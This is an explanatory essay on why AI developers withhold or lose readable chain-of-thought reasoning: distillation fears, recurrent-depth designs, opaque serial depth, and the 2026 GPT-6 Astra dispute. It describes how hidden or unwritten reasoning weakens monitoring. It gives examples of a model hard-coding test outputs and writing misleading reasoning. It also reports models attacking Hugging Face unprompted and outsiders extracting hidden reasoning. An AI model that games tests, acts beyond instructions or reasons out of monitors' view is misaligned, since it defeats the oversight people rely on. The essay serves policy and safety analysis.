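# Why AI developers limit visibility into model reasoning: competition, technical difficulty and choice

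## How AI models write out their reasoning, and how it can be hidden or lost

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Many of the most capable ones now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can check it for errors, cheating or bad intent that the final answer would not show.

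AI developers often withhold a model's written reasoning from people outside the company, and some now build models that do more of their reasoning inside the network, without producing text. One explanation is that competition leaves developers little choice. Another is that readable reasoning is technically hard to keep, and a third is that developers could show much more but choose not to. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a fragile capability that future development choices could easily destroy.

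### Tokens, layers and forward passes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe a sample model with 151,936 tokens on its list and 28 layers. The model turns each token of the text into a row of 2,048 numbers and sends the rows through the layers. Each layer is a round of arithmetic that adds information from earlier tokens to each token's row and then recomputes the row. One trip through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The model adds that token to the end of the text and starts again at the first layer. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

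In the problem 7 + 8 × 2, the addition has to wait for the multiplication because it needs the 16. A current model can do this sum in one forward pass, but the small numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. If the model computes the 16 at layer 20 (an invented figure), eight layers remain for adding the 7. Later positions in the text can also use the 16, but only from layer 21 upwards, because each layer draws only on the output of the layer below it. A new forward pass therefore gives the hidden calculation no extra layers. If a problem had thirty such steps instead of two, each depending on the one before, the model could run out of layers.

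Writing out the intermediate result avoids this problem. Once the model has written "16", that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 28 layers are available for the addition. In an ordinary transformer, only the text carries results from the last layers back to the first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this point and describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

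Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They can still finish a long calculation, because the board holds the results. In symbols, if *S*ₖ is the text after *k* forward passes and *M* is one forward pass, then

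*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. Real systems also keep a store of intermediate numbers between passes to save time (the key-value cache), but it contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without passing through something readable. The sum 7 + 8 × 2 has a depth of two. Adding up a thousand numbers has a depth of only about ten, because a machine can add all the pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For a transformer with *L* layers, rows of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the depth grows roughly as *L* × (log *T* + log *D*), so it depends mostly on the number of layers. A chain of thought a hundred times longer lets the model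 do far more work in total but hardly changes how many consecutive steps it can run without writing anything down.

None of this guarantees that a human can follow the text. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads back. On the sum above, it would write 26 as the intermediate result and still reach 23. In practice, current models' chains of thought mostly use words in their ordinary sense. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human writing.

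"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. On a hard enough task, the model cannot reach the answer without writing out steps, which the paper calls necessity. On an easier task, it may write them out anyway because training happened to make it tend to, which the paper calls propensity. Propensity is the weaker assurance, since further training can remove it. Even necessity only ensures that some of the reasoning appears, and any incriminating part may be short enough for the model to complete within a forward pass, without writing it down.

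### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness and monitorability are two properties of a chain of thought that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can use what a model writes and does to detect properties of its behaviour, such as misconduct.

Faithfulness concerns the text and the computation behind it, while monitorability also depends on who is reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as depending on both the monitor and the model, since a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text and some models produce text that is easier to understand. Monitorability also needs a standard of comparison, because if cheating is rare, a monitor that passes everything will be right nearly every time. Li, Ma and colleagues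 (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, therefore count a behaviour as monitorable only if the monitor beats a simple baseline on cases held back for the test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates the gap with the same sum. A model receives a problem too hard for it, together with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one invented chain of thought, the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It gets 16, returns to the original problem for a while, then adds 7 and answers 23. By a strict standard this text is unfaithful, because it misstates where the numbers came from. It meets a relaxed standard that METR also proposes, because it shows every major step from the clue to the answer. An attentive reader could see that the arithmetic has nothing to do with the problem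 and conclude that the model never solved it.

The same can hold for a plan to cheat. A model asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might write that the tests check only three inputs, so it will hard-code the three expected outputs. If a remark about a deadline in its instructions tipped it towards cheating, and the chain of thought never mentions the deadline, the text is not fully faithful because it leaves out a cause of the behaviour. Any competent monitor would still catch the cheat in time to block the program, but someone who wanted to know why the model cheats, so as to train it differently, would not learn about the deadline's influence from the text.

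A monitor can also fail when the text contains everything relevant, for instance because spotting the error takes expertise that the monitor lacks. The text can also be wrong and still help the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that a monitor can read a chain of thought that the model needed for its answer and still see a wrong derivation. So an unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) asks whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, which doesn't require it to contain everything.

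### Withheld reasoning and unwritten reasoning

Withheld reasoning exists as text that the developer can read, while outsiders see either nothing or something else in its place. Li and colleagues distinguish four things an observer might see: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning exactly as the model wrote it, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. Information can be lost at each step. A summary may leave out hedges, false starts and self-corrections, and may read as more coherent than the original.

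People who use a chat application commonly see such a summary. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by a cryptographer, describes what happens when paying customers connect their own software to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic send them an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which they cannot read. Their software stores the copy and returns it with the next request so that the model can carry on from where it stopped. The developer keeps full access to the raw reasoning and decides what to show outside auditors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to chains of thought, along with figures on how natural and faithful the text is and how well monitoring works.

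Unwritten reasoning happens inside the network and never becomes text. Researchers often call it latent reasoning, though the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term implicit reasoning. Some of it occurs in every forward pass of every model. The amount can grow when a model gets better at using its layers, or when its developer adds more layers or a route from the late layers back to the early ones that bypasses text. In one design with such a route, the model feeds the row of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Another design, recurrent depth, passes the internal state through the same layers several times before the next token. Both designs multiply opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without writing anything down. If a model takes a hundred steps in a row without choosing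 a token, that calculation becomes about a hundred times as long.

In this case, even the developer can't read the model's reasoning, because there is no raw text to summarise, release or show to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. They can still examine the model's actions, its final answers and the numbers inside the network. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes methods for interpreting those numbers as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

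Oversight includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that withholds a model's reasoning can still use the text for all three, but outsiders have to trust its account of what it found. If the model doesn't write its reasoning down, oversight is weaker for the developer as well as for outsiders. A developer can release withheld text whenever it chooses, provided it has kept it. To get unwritten reasoning written down, it would need to train or run the model differently, or go back to another model.

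Training can also push a chain of thought towards private shorthand or mixed languages until people struggle to follow it, even though the developer has the text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) distinguish garbled text from latent reasoning because garbling does not lengthen the stretches of reasoning that the model leaves unwritten. They suspect that engineers will find it easier to keep chains of thought legible and faithful if those stretches stay short. A single model can have all of these problems at once.

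### Three tests for a claim that a developer was pushed

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the argument from competition. Models that do not reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept to readable designs, but each developer may fear that rivals will overtake it if it does. Developers can also use technical difficulty as a justification, saying that they would have shown more of the reasoning, or kept more of it readable, if they could. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's motives, but they can ask three questions about any such claim.

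1. Does the reason explain this particular limit?
2. Do developers under the same pressure act alike?
3. Could a less restrictive measure have met the same need?

A sound reason for limiting visibility in one way may not explain limiting it in another. Fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another, is a reason to keep written reasoning from rivals, but it is not a direct reason to build a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, since a developer can keep written text secret. The savings from not writing out reasoning can't explain why a company hides text it has already paid to produce. Fear of copying is also a much stronger reason to hide reasoning from the general public than from an auditor who works on the company's premises.

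If competitive pressure determines whether developers show their models' raw reasoning, those under the same pressure should make similar choices. If one shows it and a close competitor does not, something besides shared pressure is affecting the decision. But two firms in the same market may face different pressures. The leader has more to lose from being copied than a firm that is catching up, and a company that sells access to its model earns money differently from one that gives its model away. Similar choices are also weaker evidence of competitive pressure than they seem, since companies imitate each other and share habits.

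Considering less restrictive measures means accepting that the need is real and asking how much secrecy, or how much unwritten reasoning, it requires. For example, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls for companies to publish independently verified figures for their models' opaque serial depth. Verifiers would not have to see the design; interviews with employees and a channel for staff to report false statements might be enough. Outside experts would also study how readable the models are and publish their findings, with trade secrets redacted. If these measures would protect what a company needs to protect, the need explains why the company hides the design but not why it says nothing about the design's effects. However, an alternative has to meet the company's need and also serve the people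 who lost visibility into the model's reasoning. A redacted report can inform the public about a model in general, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why the model went wrong on their task.

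## The argument that rivals would copy visible reasoning

### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mentions three considerations in this decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it tried to partly make up for them by training the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer.

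Of its reasons for hiding the chain of thought, OpenAI explained only monitoring in much detail, and that argument does not involve copying. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs such as attempts to manipulate the user. It believed this required leaving the text untrained, and it did not want to show users whatever the untrained text might contain.

User experience is a weak reason for complete secrecy. In February 2025 OpenAI introduced fuller summaries for a later model, o3-mini. A spokesperson said that an extra processing step removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and let people read the reasoning in their own language, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Those are reasons to offer a summary, but convenience didn't prevent OpenAI from also offering the raw text behind a button.

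OpenAI's announcement did not explain the remaining reason, competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He disliked the decision because customers pay for every token of reasoning but cannot see what they bought. A few months later, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, confirmed Willison's reading in a Reddit question-and-answer session quoted by TechCrunch, where he wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". He added that power users wanted to see it and that the company would look for a balance. OpenAI released the fuller o3-mini summaries within days.

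OpenAI had a lead to protect. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, its previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the better ones. The announcement did include o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems, which showed rivals what the reasoning looked like but were far too few to train a model on.

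### How one model learns from another

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, usually to make a small, cheap version of a large one. They can then use the teacher's internal numbers, including the probability it gave to every possible next token, while an outsider has only the text that the teacher returns.

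With text alone, distillation takes four steps:

1. Collect a large set of questions.
2. Put each question to the teacher and store the reply.
3. Train the student to reproduce the replies, one token at a time.
4. Test the student on questions it has not seen.

In the third step the student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's internal numbers so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. For a question *x* and a reply made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

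loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. A token to which the student gave a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds about 2.3. The student therefore has most to learn at the points where the teacher did something it did not expect.

Suppose the question is 7 + 8 × 2. If the stored reply is just "23", the student model has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one forward pass, and the reply doesn't show that the multiplication comes first. If the reply is "8 × 2 = 16, and 7 + 16 = 23", each new token takes only a small calculation, and training corrects the student at each one. The difference hardly matters for a sum this short, but when a problem has more dependent steps than the student's layers can compute in one pass, training on bare answers mostly teaches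 it to guess.

Raw reasoning also shows problem-solving habits that a tidy worked solution leaves out. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning taught o1 to notice its own mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one failed. These habits appear in the raw text, so a student model can learn to imitate them. A rival could then copy them without repeating the original developer's expensive trial and error.

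The reasoning text is also valuable to its owner as training data. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Once the model reaches a right answer, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a model gains from training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on output from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose raw reasoning is public. Before this training, Qwen scored 71.2% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 28.3% on JEEBench, which mixes physics, chemistry and mathematics. Training on R1's reasoning and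 answers together raised the scores to 79.8% and 44.8%, while training on the answers alone lowered them to 61.0% and 21.6%. The researchers suspect that Qwen's makers had already tuned it carefully for problems like these, and that training on short answers disrupted the way it worked through them.

So the premise of the copying argument holds for mathematics and science, at least for a student of this size. The evidence for programming is weaker. Full reasoning raised Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 28.9% to 33.2%, but lowered the score of a second student, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 13.1% to 10.4%.

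### The accusations of 2026

In a brief published on 23 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum treats the copying of reasoning text as among the most urgent forms of "adversarial distillation", its term for distillation by outsiders, often in breach of the developer's terms. The Forum calls chains of thought a "prime target" and notes that companies typically hide the full text from users, while would-be copiers try to extract it.

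The brief's main argument is that a copy may acquire the original model's abilities in, say, chemistry or hacking without the training that makes the original refuse dangerous requests. If that is right, secrecy protects the public as well as the developer's income. But the brief reports no test of how much safety training is lost in copying, and a company that trains a capable model from scratch can leave out the safeguards too. The argument is strongest where copying gives dangerous abilities to someone who could not otherwise have developed them.

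On the same day, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic alleged that the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

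Two of these campaigns allegedly targeted reasoning text. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, and that Moonshot tried at a later stage to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It did not say how many exchanges involved such attempts. For MiniMax, which accounts for about four-fifths of the total, Anthropic listed coding and the use of software tools as the targets, and did not mention reasoning text. Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The letter named Claude's abilities in software engineering, long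 tasks and reasoning while carrying out actions as the targets, and also did not mention reasoning text.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, rivals do want reasoning text, but much of the alleged copying used ordinary output, which a company has to show customers to sell its product. Anthropic said it had identified the three companies in the February post with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the counts.

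The accused companies said little in public. Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no formal response when iTiger published *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. The article accused American developers of double standards, since they had trained their own models on large amounts of unlicensed material. Anthropic is defending several lawsuits from music publishers over song lyrics, and argues that its use of them was fair. Alibaba had not replied to questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

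China's Ministry of Commerce responded after American accusations that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, which the company released in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also said that the practice was widespread in both countries.

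Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the February accusations in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. That debate affects whether anyone did wrong, but has much less bearing on whether developers have a reason to hide reasoning. If distillation is as common as its defenders claim, a developer that publishes raw reasoning should expect rivals to train on it, which supports Weil's prediction.

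### Whether hiding the reasoning protects a developer

Hiding the reasoning did not stop the alleged copying. In January 2025, four months after it began hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model. By the time of Anthropic's complaints, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically returned only an answer and a short summary, as Zhang and colleagues note. A developer could reply that hiding the reasoning still makes copying slower, more expensive or less complete. Assessing that claim requires knowing what a rival can still learn from the answers and summaries.

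Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 mini, whose raw reasoning OpenAI hides. They trained the Qwen student on reasoning text reconstructed from 10,000 of GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. Their headline result is that this student scored 77.6% on MATH500 and 42.3% on JEEBench, compared with 56.8% and 11.7% for a student trained directly on the answers and summaries. That direct training had made the student much worse than it was originally.

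| What the Qwen student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek R1's public reasoning and answers | 79.8% | 44.8% |

Compared with the original student model, the gains are 6.4 percentage points on MATH500 and 14.0 on JEEBench. These gains are still substantial, and the 10,000 responses cost only about $70. The student remained well behind GPT-5 mini, which scored 92.0% on MATH500 and 82.4% on JEEBench. The student's score on the programming test was unchanged at 28.9%.

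The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. A student trained on R1's public reasoning scored slightly higher than one trained on the text reconstructed from GPT-5 mini, so a rival training a similar student had no need to copy GPT-5 mini. The researchers had also used R1's open reasoning to produce the reconstructions, so some of the gain may come from R1. When they used a much weaker open model instead, the student scored 73.2% and 31.6%, against 63.2% and 19.7% for a student trained on the weaker model's own reasoning, so GPT-5 mini's output clearly helped in that case. Zhang and colleagues expect the advantage to grow when the hidden model is far better than any open model, which is the case developers worry about most, but they did not test this.

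They also ran the experiment with hidden text they knew, by treating R1 as though it hid its reasoning, and again used the weaker open model as an aid. The student trained on reconstructed text scored 71.8% on MATH500 and 36.3% on JEEBench, while the real reasoning would have taken it to 79.8% and 44.8%. Measured from the original student's scores, hiding the text deprived the imitator of almost all the gain in mathematics and about half the gain on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues say that reconstruction recovers most of the gap, because they measure from a student trained on answers and summaries. A rival would presumably not start there, since that training did more harm than good.

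Their conclusion that hiding reasoning does not prevent this kind of copying is correct, but a developer might be satisfied with reducing it. On these figures, hiding reasoning can sharply reduce what a rival learns if the rival has no good open model to help it, but achieves little if the rival has one. These results come from small student models trained on a few thousand examples, and nobody has published a comparable test on a student model near the frontier.

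The argument also depends on hidden reasoning staying hidden. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers reported in August 2026 that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the three companies have since put fixes in place.

The same researchers looked for signs that open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, had learned from such text. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude's reasoning, which makes it less likely that all reasoning models simply sound alike. The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* reports that the paper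 also implicated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

None of this proves that anyone trained on stolen reasoning. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that they had observed only behaviour consistent with it. Even if Kimi K3 learned from Claude, the similarity would not show how Moonshot got the text. Moonshot might, for instance, have asked Claude to explain its answers, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did. *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* (Raymond, 2026) points out that the study also did not demonstrate that recovered reasoning is enough to build a model as good as the one it came from.

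### The public, auditors and unwritten reasoning

The copying argument is strongest for a product that anyone can buy, because a developer cannot easily tell a rival from a customer. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every technique it lists also has innocent uses, and Anthropic says the same of individual prompts. Capping each account's usage would not help much either. On Anthropic's figures, the alleged Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might reach in a morning.

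Anthropic's February post lists other defences: software that detects suspicious patterns across accounts, stricter identity checks, information sharing with other companies, and changes that make outputs less useful for training. A developer could use all of these while showing its reasoning. But they would have to work much better than they did against the campaigns Anthropic describes, because each exchange that got through would be worth more to the copier. It seems reasonable for a developer with a clear lead to withhold raw reasoning from the public on these grounds.

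The case is weaker for a developer without such a lead. If an open model already shows reasoning that is as useful for training a student model, as R1 did in the comparison with GPT-5 mini, hiding reasoning keeps little from rivals. The same becomes true of a leading model as it ages. Fear of copying might therefore justify waiting, perhaps a year, to publish raw reasoning, but it is hard to see how it justifies never publishing it.

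Developers can control auditors' access more tightly than customers'. A developer knows who its auditors are, can bind them by contract and can have them read transcripts on its own premises without taking copies. Distillation also needs many transcripts. In the GPT-5 mini experiment, training on reconstructions from 5,000 responses left the student model at 67.0% on MATH500, below its starting score, although its JEEBench score rose to 38.8%. An auditor who reads a few hundred chains of thought and leaves with notes has nothing close to a training set. If an audit needs a very large number of transcripts, the auditor's software can run on the developer's machines and send out only the results.

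Some risk remains, because an auditor might learn something about how a developer trains its models and later work for a competitor, or might store transcripts carelessly. Anthropic also says that people setting up fraudulent accounts often exploited its programmes for security researchers, so claiming to be a researcher should not be enough to get access. These risks justify careful vetting and strict conditions but not refusing all access, and neither the Frontier Model Forum's brief nor Anthropic's post claims otherwise. A developer that shows raw reasoning to no outsiders therefore needs another explanation.

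The argument gives even less reason to build models that reason without writing, since a developer that fears copying can simply keep the text secret. Text that never existed cannot leak, which might appeal to a nervous company after the August finding, but rivals could still buy the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed reasoning from R1's answers alone, without any summary. With only the weaker open model as an aid, the student scored below its starting level in mathematics and slightly above it on JEEBench. With R1's own reasoning as an aid, it did about as well as a student trained on the real text. The reconstruction started from questions and answers, which would also be available from a model that reasons without writing.

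The developer could also no longer read the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for hiding o1's reasoning. The developer would also lose the worked solutions that Gwern described as training data for the next model.

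## The argument that competition rewards reasoning that is never written down

A developer that fears copying can keep its model's written reasoning secret, but it still has to pay to generate it. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token requires another forward pass. If a model could do part of that reasoning internally at lower cost, its developer could undercut rivals or offer a better model for the same price.

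In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) gave technical reasons for building models that reason internally instead of in writing. They thought it wasteful to compress each stretch of internal computation into a single token. They argued that a model that reasons internally can be trained without specially written examples and needs less memory than one that writes long chains of thought. They also argued that it does more arithmetic per parameter, so chips spend less time exchanging data, and that it might be capable of some kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as picturing shapes or planning movements.

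### How recurrent depth works

Their model, Huginn, uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before each token. Engineers also call this design a looped transformer. The idea goes back to a 2018 paper on "Universal Transformers", as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes. Huginn is small, with 3.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and only eight layers, which fall into three groups:

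1. Two input layers turn the text into rows of numbers.
2. Four middle layers combine those rows with a working state, which starts out as random numbers, and produce a new working state. The model then runs the same four layers again on the new state, as many times as its operator chooses.
3. Two output layers turn the last working state into a probability for every possible next token.

In symbols, if *x* is the text, *P* the input layers, *R* the repeated block, *C* the output layers and *r* the number of loops,

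*e* = *P*(*x*), *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*, and *p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

The rows *e* enter the block again on every loop, which keeps the process stable. With *r* loops, the state passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, so 32 loops make 132 layers, though the model only has parameters for eight. To calculate 7 + 8 × 2, the model could multiply 8 by 2 in one loop and add 7 in the next, without writing down the 16.

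During training, Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that the finished model would work across a range of loop counts. The model can also stop automatically when another loop no longer changes its prediction. With this rule, it stopped early on high-school mathematics and ran about 3.5 loops longer on moral dilemmas.

Getting this to work took three training runs. In the first, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the working state, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third run succeeded after changes to the layers and a much lower learning rate. With only one loop, that model solved almost none of the school mathematics problems it was tested on.

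### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure opaque serial depth by treating the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and marking some points in the circuit as readable, normally the tokens. The depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through a readable point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers calculate an upper limit. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, this limit ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

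Sheffield and colleagues count somewhat differently and get 1,954 steps for that same smallest model. Two depth figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

where *D* is the length of each row of numbers and *T* is the length of the text in tokens.

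In a model with 32 layers, rows of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth is 64 × 80 = 5,120 steps, the same as for an ordinary 64-layer model. If either model then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs 64,000 layers one after another, but it must write a token after every 64, so the longest hidden stretch is still 5,120 steps.

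In a basic looped transformer, the working state starts afresh with each token, so the number of loops limits the depth of hidden computation. Designs that feed the last row of numbers back into the model carry a hidden state from token to token and have no such limit. At 64 layers per step, they run through 64,000 hidden layers in 1,000 steps, and the total keeps growing for as long as the model runs.

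A cap can still be high. The 32-layer model in the example would reach a depth of about 82,000 steps if it looped 32 times, while Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeded 17,000 steps. By the same approximation, Huginn at 32 loops has a depth of only about 10,700 steps because its repeated block is so small.

### When loops share memory

The cap also depends on the key-value cache, which stores intermediate numbers for earlier tokens. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for those tokens. A looped model can follow the same rule by keeping a separate cache for each loop, so that loop 1 reads only what loop 1 stored.

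*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that keeping a separate store for each loop multiplies the cache by the number of loops, which makes many designs impractical when memory is limited. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* proposes an architecture to prevent this growth. Developers therefore have a reason to let loops share memory, and some ways of sharing it allow hidden information to pass from one token to the next.

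Geiping and colleagues tried giving the model a fixed number of slots and letting later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model starts loop 1 for the next token, it can read the result of the previous token's loop 17, build on it for 16 more loops, and pass the new result on in the same way. Each token then adds 16 loops, or 64 layers, to a calculation that never has to pass through the text. After 1,000 tokens the hidden path is 64,000 layers long, although no single token used more than 32 loops. The model still writes a token each time, but the tokens could be filler.

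Sharing did not worsen Huginn's performance on a test of conversation, even with only four slots. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops per token and makes the hidden route even more direct. These results don't show whether a trained model would use such a route for long calculations, but a developer that reports only its model's number of loops per token has not shown that the hidden depth is limited.

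### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its forthcoming flagship model. According to a summary in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, but researchers inside and outside the company feared that rivals would take it further.

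The reported motive was efficiency. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, links this to business customers' complaints about the price of the best models. He says the design saves computing power, but running a block of layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running a block with twice as many layers. The more obvious saving is in the parameters that chips have to store and move. Kahn adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distill. OpenAI already withheld its models' raw reasoning, so that benefit was probably small.

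Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

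Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he did not want confused reporting to set off "a race into unmonitorability". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architectural changes. He promised to share more about Astra's design later.

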